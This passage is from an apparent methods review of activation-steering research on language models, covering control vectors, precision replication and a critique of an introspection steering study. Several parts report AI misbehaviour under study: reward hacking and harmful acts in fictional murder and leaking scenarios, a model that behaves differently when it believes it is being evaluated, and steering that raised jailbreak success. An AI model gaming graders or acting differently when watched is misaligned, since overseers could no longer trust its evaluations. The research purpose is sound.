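| | Random | 17 | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | Grading | 0.881 | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.796 |
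| | Random | 0.853 | 0.841 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

The grading vector had a steady effect on reward hacking (satisfying a flawed grading rule at the expense of the task itself) and on TruthfulQA, while the random vector had almost no effect on either. The random vector also changed most personality scores by only a few points.

In the leaking scenario, by contrast, the random vector lowered the leaking rate by 46 points between −0.3 and +0.3, from 94% to 48%, while the grading vector raised it by 58 points. All the rates in the two scenarios are multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 runs per setting. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the random vector's effect is about 31 to 61 points, so chance variation between runs can't explain the drop.

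The random vector's effect on leaking also grew steadily with strength, so an arbitrary direction can produce the pattern that researchers often take as a sign that a vector controls the behaviour.

The reader concluded that the two scenarios are informative only at strengths of ±0.1. At those strengths, the grading vector changed the rate in the murder scenario by 34 points, and the random vector changed it by 6. In the leaking scenario, both vectors changed the rate by 16 points, in opposite directions, so the size of the effect doesn't distinguish them even with the weaker steering.

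A single random vector is enough to show that an arbitrary direction can alter the leaking rate. More vectors would be needed to show that arbitrary directions generally leave TruthfulQA scores unchanged, because another vector might change them.

### Why random noise can be too weak

Most random vectors have only a small component along the directions that the model uses. In a residual stream of d numbers, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√d along any particular direction, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. If some direction controls refusal, a random vector typically moves the activations along it less than 2% as far as a refusal vector of the same length does. Even if 100 independent directions mattered to a behaviour, the random vector's component in the space they span would be only about √(100/4,096) ≈ 16% of its length.

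Contrast vectors come from real activations, so they tend to lie in directions the model uses, and they can overlap considerably. Deng's three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.87, partly because Deng subtracted the same neutral prompt from all three. A researcher who compares the empathy vector only with random noise can't tell whether its effect comes from empathy or from what the three vectors have in common.

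Xu's results show why random noise is a weak control. In Gemma, the analogy vector worked best at a strength of 1, and the scores collapsed from 1.5 upwards. Random vectors of the same length left the scores unchanged even at 2, so they reproduced neither the vector's effect on analogies nor the damage. A vector can therefore outperform random noise simply because it disturbs the model more.

One remedy is to match the comparison vectors to the target vector on how much they disturb the model's output, as well as on length. Xu measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. A researcher could raise the strength of each comparison vector until its KL divergence equals the target's, and then compare the behaviour. The researcher would also need to check for incoherent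 replies, which a scoring program may count as successes.

Another option is to swap the two halves of randomly chosen contrast pairs and recompute the vector. The new vector still comes from the model's activations on the same texts, but the target property mostly cancels out.

### What an unrelated contrast can refute

If a vector built from an unrelated contrast also has a strong effect, then a large effect is not enough to show that the target vector worked through its concept. The target vector may still have done so, since two vectors can change the same behaviour through different mechanisms.

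The contrast may also be more closely related than it looks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors (2026)* reports that steering for other behaviours raised jailbreak success rates by up to 57% or lowered them by up to 50%, and attributes this to overlap with the directions that control refusal. Tan and colleagues also warn that a vector may not correspond to the concept a researcher intended.

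Researchers should report the cosine similarity between the target and each comparison vector. If the similarity is 0.2 and the effect is roughly proportional to the strength of the intervention, the overlap accounts for about a fifth of the target's effect. If the comparison vector still produces the full effect, it must also influence the behaviour in some other way. Researchers can test this by projecting the target direction out of the comparison vector, rescaling the result and repeating the intervention.

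A weak effect from an unrelated contrast is also limited evidence. If 19 such contrasts have no effect, the target vector contains something they lack, but that could be any feature that differs between the two sides of its contrast pairs. To find out which feature matters, researchers need contrasts closely related to the target.

The original pairs in the grading experiment differed both in who would evaluate the answer and in what the evaluator would reward, since the script checked for a correct answer and the person rated overall quality. To separate these differences, the reader who repeated the experiment wrote all four combinations and computed a direction for each difference. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the direction for machine versus human and 0.76 to the direction for correctness versus quality.

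After removing the overlap between these two directions, the reader steered with each separately. The murder rate was 72% at both +0.1 and −0.1 with the machine–human vector, but changed from 56% to 78% with the correctness–quality vector. The reward-hacking gap changed more with the machine–human vector (from 12 to 23) than with the correctness–quality vector (from 18 to 15). "Automated grading" thus covers at least two features, which seem to affect different behaviours. The separation was less clear at ±0.3, where the machine–human vector also changed the murder rate, from 32% to 74%.

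The original team made a related comparison, using a vector for the difference between a human grader and no grader. Steering away from the human grader with this vector did not increase misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios, so moving away from human evaluation probably did not cause the harm.

The team also ran a test without steering, in which they rewrote prompts to vary how much they looked like automatically graded tasks. Preliminary results pointed the same way as the steering results. This test avoids the problem of arbitrary directions, but the rewritten prompts can still differ in unintended ways.

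Researchers can also test a method on a model whose hidden behaviour they trained themselves. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, probably the paper behind the label hua_et_al, describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it act during evaluation as if it were deployed. By contrast, nobody knows how GLM-5 would behave if it did not suspect a test.

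## What must a replication include before results are reported?

Researchers can report an effect found in a 4-bit model as a finding about the released model once they have repeated the experiment at reference precision, with the claim, settings and prompts fixed beforehand. The repeat run takes the most compute, but it can't make up for a claim chosen after seeing the results or scoring code that was never checked, so researchers need to fix the claim and check the code first.

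| Step | What to do | Why at this point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Write down the claim, the outcome measure and the equivalence margin | Once results exist, they can influence all three |
| 2 | Test the harness | A fault found later would mean choosing the layer and strength again |
| 3 | Choose the layer and strength on development prompts | The best setting's score is partly luck, so these prompts can't also measure the effect |
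| 4 | Freeze the vector, settings, held-out prompts and scoring code | A dated copy lets others see what changed afterwards |
| 5 | Run varied held-out prompts with no vector, the target vector and comparison vectors | The comparison vectors show what any disturbance of that size does |
| 6 | Repeat step 5 at reference precision | Without this run, rounding could explain the result |
| 7 | Report every condition | Leaving out the failures makes the rest look more convincing |

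### Fixing the claim first

A useful claim is one that the results could contradict, such as "adding this vector at layer 16 with α = 4 raises the share of friendly replies by at least 5 points at both precisions". Researchers in psychology and medicine often preregister such claims, meaning they file them publicly before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* for doing the same when the subject is a language model.

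Anchoring is the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro simulated a test of anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by picking a different combination. A steering experiment also requires choosing the layer, strength, token positions and number format.

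Vaccaro's template also calls for the pilot history, including how many prompt versions the researcher tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know if the registered prompt was the one that worked. Researchers can change the plan in response to early results if the plan includes a rule for doing so, such as using easier problems at both precisions if the quantised model's baseline accuracy is below 20%.

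It also helps to write down in advance what to conclude from each possible result. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers committed a dated plan before every paid run, including what they would conclude from a null or unfavourable result. Two of these conclusions ended up applying, and the paper reports both.

Bhandari and Wade froze their first plan on 24 June 2026 and had made ten dated entries in their record of deviations by mid-August. One entry was a rule, based on a re-analysis of existing data, to exclude steering strengths with high failure rates when setting a target for reasoning length. Because they recorded this, readers can treat those results as exploratory. Makarov ran equivalence tests with margins set before the run (10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity) but didn't register them, so readers can't verify when the margins were set. Makarov also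 used the same 3,000 prompts to choose the settings and measure the final effects, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

### The crossed precision design

If a researcher repeats a 4-bit experiment from scratch at reference precision, both the model and the vector change. To separate their effects, the researcher computes one vector at each precision from the same contrast pairs, then applies both vectors to both versions of the model. Each version also needs a baseline run with no vector, so the researcher measures four effects from six runs.

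| | Effect in the reference model | Effect in the quantised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector computed at reference precision | A | B |
| Vector computed at low precision | C | D |

The precision contrast when each model uses its own vector is D − A, and it splits into two parts:

D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

B − A is the change in the model's response to the same vector. D − B is the effect of changing the vector within the quantised model. In the invented results below, the unsteered model gives friendly replies to 60% of prompts at reference precision and 48% after quantisation.

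| Pattern | A | B | C | D | D − A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed vector | +15 | +15 | +9 | +9 | −6 |
| Changed response to the same vector | +15 | +9 | +15 | +9 | −6 |
| Changed baseline only | +15 | +15 | +15 | +15 | 0 |
| Each model responds best to its own vector | +15 | +9 | +9 | +15 | 0 |

A researcher who measured only A and D couldn't tell the first pattern from the second, or the third from the fourth. In the fourth pattern, the effect looks stable because each vector suits the model it came from, but moving a vector between precisions would weaken the effect. The split into two parts also changes if it goes through C instead of B, becoming (C − A) + (D − C), so researchers should report all four effects as well as the split.

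A change in the quantised model's baseline can be mistaken for a change in its response to the vector. If the model already gives friendly replies 95% of the time, for example, no vector can add 15 points. For a score that comes from a single pass over the prompt, the researcher can test for this by copying the reference model's unsteered residual stream into the quantised model at the steered layer, at every token position, and then adding the vector. This removes the influence of rounding in the earlier layers. If the effect returns to +15, the shifted baseline had reduced it, whereas if it stays at +9, the later layers respond differently.

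A replication should include one set of runs with the vectors at their original lengths and another with their lengths made equal. If the changed-vector pattern disappears when the lengths are equal, quantisation altered the vector's length, not its direction. The researcher should also repeat the design with several fresh sets of contrast pairs, because a single set may by chance give an unusually good vector at one precision.

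If the conditions are independent and equally variable, comparing two vectors within one model needs about half as many prompts as comparing numerical precisions to reach the same standard error. This is because the quantised baseline cancels in D − B, which leaves two conditions instead of four.

Bhandari and Wade measured A and D. They left B for later work but released their vectors, so another team could run B and C without extracting any. Makarov measured A, B and D, and found little difference between B and D. Neither study measured C, which matters most to someone who found a direction in a 4-bit model, because it applies that same vector to the model as released.

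### Fixed strength or matched effect

The crossed design requires the same steering strength, α, throughout, because otherwise the strength would change along with the model. A fixed α also suits a test of a published recipe, because people who download the vector will probably use the published strength. If the effect is smaller in one model but a higher α restores it, the accurate conclusion is that this model needs a higher α.

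Comparing interventions at strengths that produce the same intended effect suits questions about side effects, and it can reverse the answer. At a strength of 3, Makarov's best clustered map for Granite produced text with 17% higher perplexity than the ordinary vector, so it seemed to do more damage. But it also removed much more toxicity. The ordinary vector needed a strength of about 4.4 to remove as much, and in that matched comparison the clustered map's perplexity was 12.5% lower.

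When comparing two interventions, the researcher should use development prompts to find the strengths at which their intended effects match, then check the match on held-out prompts. If the held-out effects are 12 and 18 points instead of 15 and 15, a difference in side effects may only reflect that one intervention was applied more strongly.

### Which result permits which claim

Suppose steering raises the score by 15 points at 4 bits, and the researcher decided beforehand that differences of up to 3 points don't matter. The first four rows below are for large samples at both precisions, and the last is for small ones.

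| Result at reference precision | Effect (95% interval) | Precision contrast (90% interval) | Permitted claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | +15 (+13 to +17) | 0 (−2 to +2) | The effect is the same at both precisions to within 3 points |
| Smaller | +6 (+4 to +8) | +9 (+7 to +11) | The vector works in the released model, but the 4-bit result overstates its effect |
| Absent | 0 (−2 to +2) | +15 (+13 to +17) | The effect belongs to the quantised version; any effect in the released model is under 3 points |
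| Reversed | −6 (−8 to −4) | +21 (+19 to +23) | The vector has the opposite effect in the released model |
| Too imprecise | +9 (−3 to +21) | +6 (−8 to +20) | The vector works at 4 bits, and its effect in the released model is unknown |

A replication can report an effect as absent only if its interval rules out effects large enough to matter. An interval from −3 to +21 includes zero but does not meet this standard, because it also includes the full 15 points. A contrast with an interval from +1 to +5 would show that numerical precision makes a difference, but not whether that difference is large enough to matter.

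The rule for labelling results should cover both directions. Bhandari and Wade's three labels include "Meaningfully Worse" but no label for a meaningfully better result. If steering had clearly done less harm in a quantised model, they would have had to label the result "Inconclusive".

All these claims apply to one model, one quantisation method and one range of prompts, and concern only the size of the effect. A replication may reproduce that size without reproducing the evidence that this particular direction matters, for example if the target vector outranks the comparison vectors at 4 bits but not at reference precision.

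### When a replication finds nothing

A broken harness can also produce a null result. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an attempt to repeat work by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, on whether a model notices when someone inserts a concept into its activations. The model detected no inserted concepts in 400 trials and gave no false alarms in 80 others, and trying four layers and a fine grid of strengths did not change the result.

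If all 400 trials had used a workable layer and strength, and the model had detected the insertion 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no detections would have been under 2%. If only 20 trials had used a workable layer and strength, even a 10% detection rate would have produced no detections 12% of the time.

A harness that never adds the vector, or a judge that never recognises a detection, would also give zero detections and zero false alarms. To rule out these faults, a researcher could check that the same vectors make the model write about the inserted concept, and that the judge accepts a prewritten successful answer. The post's author suggests, with little confidence, that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training, but that explanation is worth considering only after such checks.

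If an effect was first found at 4 bits, the best check is to reproduce it at 4 bits with the new harness. If the effect appears at 4 bits but not at reference precision, the harness probably didn't cause the difference. If it doesn't appear at 4 bits either, the researcher has failed to reproduce the experiment and has learned nothing yet about precision.

The replication also needs enough prompts to detect an effect smaller than the published one. Vaccaro cites a large project in psychology in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects in the replications were about half the original size. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

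### What the reference run costs

The memory a 70-billion-parameter model needs depends on its weights, the attention cache and the batch size (Harvard Edge, *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?*, 2026). Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* adds 20% for overhead.

| Weights stored at | Weights alone | With 20% added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 140 GB | 168 GB |
| 8 bits | 70 GB | 84 GB |
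| 4 bits | 35 GB | 42 GB |

The 20% overhead is only a rule of thumb. Llama 3 70B caches about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so 16 replies of 2,048 tokens need about 11 gigabytes. That batch might just fit on two 80-gigabyte processors, although the rule gives a total of 168 gigabytes. The crossed design needs no extra memory, because the researcher can load one version of the model at a time and save its vectors and replies.

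### Fallbacks when the full run is too expensive

| Fallback | What it can establish | What it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offloading | Everything the full run could | Large samples of long replies in a reasonable time |
| Shared remote access | The effect at reference precision, for hosted models | Anything about models the service doesn't host |
| Subset of prompts at reference precision | Whether a large effect survives | Equivalence within a narrow margin |
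| 8-bit run | Whether the effect depends on 4-bit rounding | The effect at reference precision |
| Smaller model of the same family | Whether the method works, and how precision affects the smaller model | How precision affects the larger model |

Offloading keeps most of the weights in main memory and copies each layer's weights to the graphics processor when that layer runs. The arithmetic can stay the same, but the model runs much more slowly. Copying 140 gigabytes at 25 gigabytes per second takes 5.6 seconds, and the model needs all its weights for every new token, so a batch of 16 replies of 200 tokens takes about 19 minutes. Running 200 prompts in the reference model with no vector and with each of the two crossed vectors takes about 12 hours, not counting any comparison vectors. If the score comes from a single pass over each prompt, the same three conditions take a few minutes.

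Shared services are a better option for some models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded and runs researchers' interventions on them. The software describes each intervention as a file that researchers can save, put under version control and share. NDIF gives researchers free access to Llama 3.1 models of several sizes and to DeepSeek-R1 models. According to NDIF, it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *eDIF* (2025) describes a compatible European service.

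A researcher can compute a vector from a 4-bit model at home and apply it to the hosted model. They should record the number format of the hosted weights, which may not be at reference precision. Several users share each copy of a hosted model, so it is also sensible to repeat the baseline to see how much it varies.

For a partial reference run, the researcher should draw the prompts at random from the evaluation set, not pick the ones on which steering worked best at 4 bits. The 4-bit results on the remaining prompts can then sharpen the estimate:

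estimated reference effect = r̄ + b × (Q̄ − q̄)

where r̄ and q̄ are the average effects on the subset at reference precision and 4 bits, Q̄ is the average 4-bit effect on all prompts, and b is the slope of the reference effects on the 4-bit ones. If steering adds 12 points at reference precision and 14 at 4 bits on the subset, 16 points at 4 bits on all prompts, and b is 0.8, the estimate is 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 13.6 points.

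Combining results from both precisions helps more when the effects on individual prompts are strongly correlated between them. If 2,000 prompts are run at 4 bits and 200 of those are also run at reference precision, a correlation of 0.8 makes the estimate about as precise as one from 470 prompts run only at reference precision. A correlation of 0.3 makes it equivalent to only about 220. The gain is therefore smallest when quantisation changes which prompts respond to steering.

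An 8-bit run is more useful for refuting an effect than for confirming it. If a 15-point effect at 4 bits disappears at 8 bits, the researcher has good reason to suspect the 4-bit rounding. If the effect stays at 15 points, it probably also exists at 16 bits, because 8-bit vectors and baselines have mostly stayed close to the originals. But the researcher should report the effect as measured at 4 and 8 bits and only inferred at 16. For a 70-billion-parameter model, even the 8-bit version is likely to need more than one 80-gigabyte GPU.

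A smaller model is useful for trying out the crossed design and finding faults in the harness, but it is a poor substitute for the larger model because a direction may matter at one size and not at another, as Aamir and Bin Adil found in Qwen. Much of what researchers know about model internals comes from weak models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU. Bhandari and Wade considered a 70-billion-parameter model as their fourth but chose the 9-billion-parameter Gemma instead.

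If the developer released only low-precision weights, there is nothing further to test in step 6. The researcher can claim an effect in the model as released, but can't estimate how weight precision changes it. Repeating the run on a BF16 conversion shows only whether the low-precision arithmetic affects the result.

### Existing standards and the objections to them

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) conclude that interpretability research has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

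A draft audit for activation patching has ten steps, from defining the behaviour to reproducing some of the results and trying other metrics. In an invented medical example, the auditors reproduce a study's main plots, then find that several supposedly important components have no effect when the auditors measure the logit difference instead of the probability. The study's prompts, baselines and code were sound, so a successful rerun alone would have given false reassurance.

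*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated checker that runs a project's code and fills in a pass-or-fail list. In one example, a project completed every step of its plan and reported strong support for its hypothesis, even though the circuit it identified scored −4.2% of the baseline. A preregistered plan wouldn't have prevented this, so someone also has to compare the conclusion with the numbers.

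Preregistration is useful even when experiments are cheap, although Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt its benefit for an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Cheap runs make it easier to try hundreds of settings and report only the one that worked. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because the code reproduces only the settings the researcher kept. Preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results, as Vaccaro notes, although researchers may also choose to preregister different kinds of questions.

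Rigid plans can discourage unexpected discoveries. Lan and colleagues also consider whether interpretability is too young, or changes too fast, for fixed standards, and they propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise. These concerns are a good reason not to apply all seven steps to every idea. A researcher may need to try dozens of directions before finding one worth testing, and 4-bit models are well suited to that search. Exploratory results are still worth publishing if the researcher labels them as exploratory and reports how many directions failed. The full procedure is necessary once the researcher claims that an effect holds in the released model.

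### What to publish

| Item | What to include |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The checkpoint hash, a code computed from the weight files that changes if the files do |
| Quantisation | Method, settings, library version, and any parts kept at higher precision |
| Software and hardware | Versions, processor type, batch size, random seeds |
| Prompts | Exact text and templates, divided into contrast pairs, development prompts and held-out prompts |
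| Vectors | Target and comparison vectors from each precision, with original lengths, layers and token positions |
| Raw outputs | Every reply and its score, including failed and unfinished replies |
| Scoring | Parser code, the judge's version and instructions, and any human labels |
| Plan and deviations | The dated plan, the pilot history and every later change |

Bhandari and Wade come close to this. They released 105 result files, their vectors, the frozen plan, the dated deviations and the analysis code. Their reproducibility statement gives the versions of PyTorch and Transformers but not of bitsandbytes, the library that did the quantisation. They also stored every vector at length 1, so checking whether quantisation changed the vectors' lengths requires extracting them again.

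## What remains to be checked in a published 4-bit experiment?

In February 2026, Dadfar reported that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 describe their own processing in words that correlate with their activations, and that adding a vector makes Llama use more of these words. Both results come from 4-bit models, and Dadfar did not repeat them at reference precision. The steering result is fairly solid for the prompts and models in the experiment, although it is unclear what the vector represents. The evidence for the correlation is weaker, and a later replication attempt failed to confirm it. Dadfar does not claim that the models understand themselves.

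### A thousand observations of one question

The prompt calls for 1,000 numbered observations in a single reply, a length that is meant to exhaust the model's stock answers long before the end. In each observation, the model should examine what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", without answering it. It may invent words for what it finds, report nothing, or end on a single word. Another version, which Dadfar calls deflationary, describes the model as "statistical pattern-matching with no interiority". Ten control sessions used a similar prompt for observations of a forest at dawn, and the replies contained no introspective vocabulary, so the numbered format alone doesn't produce it.

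Dadfar's steering batches for the 8B and 70B Llama models used only the neutral and deflationary prompts. Both contain the same question, so the runs can't show how the effect varies between questions. Dadfar proposes testing others, such as "How do you process language?" The paper also quotes the deflationary prompt in two wordings, one more emphatic than the other, so anyone repeating the work should take the exact text from the published scripts.

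### A direction taken from the word "glint"

The word "glint" had occasionally appeared when commercial models described themselves in earlier trials. Dadfar therefore had Llama-3.1-8B write ten texts examining its own processing and ten describing sunrise over a lake, and recorded the last layer's output wherever the model wrote "glint". The average cosine similarity was 0.96 among the self-descriptions and 0.97 among the lake scenes, but 0.53 between the two groups. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' means, scaled to length 1.

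The subtraction largely cancels the word itself but leaves any other difference between the two kinds of text. The self-description prompt included instructions to work step by step and "report any glints", defined as moments of recognition or activation. The vector may therefore partly encode an instruction to list glints. Some steered replies do contain list items labelled "Glint", and some runs of the smaller model ended on that word.

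To check that the vector generalises, Dadfar measured how far 40 new prompts, half of them introspective, lay along it. The means of the introspective and other prompts were 4.27 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d, 95% interval 3.08 to 6.51). A pilot with ten prompts had given 8.87. Dadfar reports both figures, treats 4.27 as reliable and attributes the higher pilot figure to the small sample. Small samples do inflate Cohen's d, but only by about 10% on average with five prompts per group. Chance and the more varied prompts in the larger test probably explain most of the fall.

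Only one of the 40 prompts fell where the groups overlap. It was about the architecture of computer processors, and Dadfar attributes its high value to frequent use of the word "processing". The vector may respond to text about processing in general, not only to a model's descriptions of itself.

The origin of the vector for the larger model is unclear. Dadfar describes extracting a vector from the 8B model and says that all later experiments used it. This can't be literally true, because the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions in the 8B model and 8,192 in the 70B model. The paper reports a separate cosine similarity to the refusal direction for each model (−0.026 and 0.063), so Dadfar probably extracted another vector from the 70B model, but the paper doesn't describe how. According to the paper, the public archive includes the vectors. Checking their dimensions would show whether there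 were two, and repeating the extraction on the 70B model would show whether the archived vector can be reproduced.

Dadfar also took the vector from the last layer but added it near the start of the model, at layer 2 of 32 or layer 5 of 80. Because all layers share the residual stream, a direction can keep its meaning across them, but it may not. A useful comparison would be to compute a vector from the same texts at layer 5 and add it there. If that vector had no effect, it would be hard to argue that layer 5 represents self-examination along the original direction.

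### What steering changed

The outcome is the number of introspective marker words per 1,000 characters. Dadfar steered the 70B model at a strength of 2.6, with 50 runs per condition.

| Prompt | Unsteered | Steered | Effect size (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 13.84 | 16.59 | 0.62 |
| Deflationary | 10.50 | 13.55 | 0.70 |
| Both pooled | | | 0.59 |

An effect size of 0.59 means that a randomly chosen steered run scores higher than a randomly chosen unsteered one about 66% of the time. Mechanical words such as "statistical" hardly changed. In the 8B model, the average rose similarly, from 11.2 to 14.1 (d = 0.47). Changing the prompt had a larger effect than steering, shifting the unsteered scores by 1.17 standard deviations.

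The analysis used 191 runs, although the figure is often given with N = 200. Dadfar excluded nine steered runs under the neutral prompt because they had fallen into long repetitive loops. Keeping them would have made the effect larger, he notes, so excluding them was cautious. However, he also reports in the discussion that such loops were more frequent when steering worked against the deflationary prompt, and he mentions no exclusions there. If looping runs remain in that condition, they may have inflated its score.

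The 8B statistics also contain a small inconsistency. Dadfar reports p = 0.046 for the neutral prompt (d = 0.53) and p = 0.010 for the deflationary one (d = 0.42), and attributes the lower p-value to a smaller variance. But d already accounts for variance. With 50 runs per condition, an ordinary t-test would give about 0.01 and 0.04, so the two p-values may be swapped. Both are below 0.05 either way.

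### Was the vector special?

Dadfar used comparison vectors but reported their results only for the 8B model. Under five random directions, the model wrote about its processing in an analytical third-person style, whereas the "glint" vector led to sentences such as "I feel a slight hesitation". This is useful evidence that the "glint" effect is not a generic disturbance. But the paper gives no marker-word scores for the random vectors, and even if the "glint" vector had outscored all five, the rank test could not give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. One of the random-vector replies mentions a request for 50 observations, so this control seems to have used a shorter task than the main experiment.

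This control matters more for the 70B model, because the steering vector was very large relative to activations at layer 5. Dadfar reports the longest layer-5 activation in texts about surges, and these peaks averaged 3.04 for electrical surges and 2.59 for crowds. A steering vector of length 2.6 is about as long as these peaks. The comparison should include random vectors of the same length and vectors from unrelated contrasts. Some of these contrasts could keep the word "glint", such as a glint on a knife versus a glint on a lake.

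Dadfar steered each layer in turn and kept the one that increased introspective vocabulary most. The main batches were new runs, so luck in the search can't have directly inflated their scores, but the layer may still suit this one question unusually well.

The search results are also hard to interpret. The paper reports increases of 179 marker words per 1,000 characters at the best layer of the 8B model and 137.7 in the 70B model, whereas the main experiment found increases of about three. At a density of 179, a marker word would appear every five or six characters, and the text would contain almost nothing else. Either these are raw counts, or the search picked layers where the model repeated itself. The paper also gives two figures for how far the 8B model's best layer exceeded the runner-up, about threefold in one place and 1.5-fold in another.

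A count of marker words can also rise without any change in what the model claims about itself. "A brief hesitation" and "a flicker" may describe the same thing, but probably only one of them is on the list. Dadfar found at most two marker words across three unrelated tasks (code, a recipe and an explanation of photosynthesis), even at a strength of 4, which shows that the vector doesn't insert these words everywhere. The extra words in the self-descriptions may still add no content, and blinded readers could check this in a sample of the saved replies.

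The claim that steering preserves refusal rests on three harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. A model that complied with half of such requests would have a one-in-eight chance of refusing all three. Dadfar calls the check preliminary and asks for a larger one. The low cosine similarity to the refusal direction cannot replace that larger check, since quantised models have lost much of their refusal behaviour while the direction hardly changed.

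### "Loop" and autocorrelation

For the main correlation, Dadfar ran the 70B model 50 times without steering. In each run, Dadfar counted "loop" and related words, such as "recursive" and "circular", and recorded the length of the layer-5 activation at every token. Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each length and the one before it. It is high when the lengths change steadily, as in 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, and near zero when they vary randomly. Runs with more "loop" words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). The measure uses only the lengths of the activations, so it can't show that their directions repeat.

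Several of the paper's checks go beyond those in many steering studies. Dadfar had the model write 25 texts about things that actually loop, such as roller coasters and knitting. These contained about nine times as many "loop" words per text, but the correlation was only 0.05. The same kind of check counted against another finding. "Surge" words correlated with the largest activation in ordinary descriptions (r = 0.60) as well as in self-descriptions (r = 0.44), so Dadfar classed that correlation as general. All nine main tests remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The paper also reports failures, including a correlation of 0.45 for "resonance" in Qwen that fell to −0.04 after an adjustment for length.

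The descriptive control used 25 texts, too few to show clearly that its correlation of 0.05 differs from the original 0.44. The 95% intervals are about −0.35 to +0.44 for the control and 0.18 to 0.64 for the original, and a direct test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.10. About 90 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

Length is a more serious concern. The counts are totals per run, so longer replies tend to contain more "loop" words, and a long reply that repeats itself may also have higher autocorrelation. Dadfar chose not to correct for length, on the grounds that deeper self-examination causes longer replies. Even if it does, replies also vary in length by chance. A partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that length can account for:

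r′ = (r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If text length correlates at 0.3 with both the word count and autocorrelation, controlling for length reduces a correlation of 0.44 between them to 0.38. If length correlates at 0.6 with both, the correlation falls to 0.13. Dadfar argues that the descriptive texts rule out an effect of length because they were longer still. But length can produce a correlation only if it varies between runs, so it would produce none among long texts of similar length.

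The control words give similar evidence. The word "pull", which the prompt uses for each observation, correlated with autocorrelation at r = 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop". Dadfar's explanation is that "pull" reflects the structure of the output by design. "Loop" may also partly reflect that structure, if runs with more observations repeat more of their wording.

In 50 runs of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, "mirror" words correlated at 0.62 with slow oscillations in the length of the activations, compared with −0.09 in descriptive texts. The difference is clear (p ≈ 0.002), and the correlation was still 0.60 after Dadfar divided the measure by the number of tokens. But Dadfar did not steer Qwen, and both the word and the measurement differ from Llama's. The Qwen results therefore support the broad idea that some introspective words correlate with some property of the activations,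 which is a much weaker claim than that the "loop" result replicates.

Steering produced one more correlation in Llama, between "shimmer" words and variation in the length of the activations (r = 0.36 for the changes within 70 pairs of runs). It could partly be an artefact, because Dadfar recorded activations at the same layer that received the vector. Suppose every activation has length 2.5, and its component along the steering direction varies between −0.5 and +0.5. Adding a steering vector of length 2.5 makes the length vary between √10 ≈ 3.2 and √15 ≈ 3.9, although it was constant before. Recording the activations just before adding the vector would avoid this.

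### A failed replication

In March 2026, another researcher deposited the data and code of a replication attempt. *Replication Data* (2026) reports in its summary that the correlations do not hold after correcting for length or when tested across models. The repetition was reproducible, with the models' vocabulary narrowing and the models settling into cycles, but the summary attributes this to long replies in general, not to self-description.

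This result is what one would expect if length and repetition produced the "loop" correlation. It should also be treated with some caution, because the summary omits effect sizes and the number format, so others would need to rerun the deposited code. The summary covers the correlations but does not mention steering, so it does not challenge the increase in marker words that Dadfar reported.

### Runs that would close the gaps

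The first three checks below need no new replies if the files in Dadfar's archive are complete.

| Gap | What to run | Result that would weaken the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The partial correlation for "loop", with length held constant | It is close to zero |
| Looping runs | One exclusion rule for all four steering conditions | The effect under the deflationary prompt shrinks or vanishes |
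| Marker words | A recount without "glint" and its near-synonyms, and blind ratings of a sample | Most of the increase disappears |
| Vector for the 70B model | A new extraction from that model, with every setting recorded | The new vector points elsewhere or has no effect |
| Comparison vectors | At least 19 unrelated contrasts in the 70B model, at the same layer and length | Several add about three marker words per 1,000 characters |
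| Choice of layer | Several runs per layer on some questions, then a final test on others | The advantage of layer 5 doesn't carry over |
| Few prompts | 50 questions, with two steered and two unsteered replies to each | The average effect is near zero, or many questions reverse |
| Refusal | A few hundred harmful requests, with and without steering | Refusals fall noticeably under steering |

### Repeating the experiment at reference precision

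Dadfar lists the lack of a full-precision run as a limitation of the 70B experiments. The 8B batch and the Qwen runs also used 4-bit models, so none of the main results has a 16-bit run for comparison. Rounding could affect these results because NF4 made text slightly more repetitive in Makarov's tests of two small models, and repetition may raise both the number of "loop" words and the autocorrelation.

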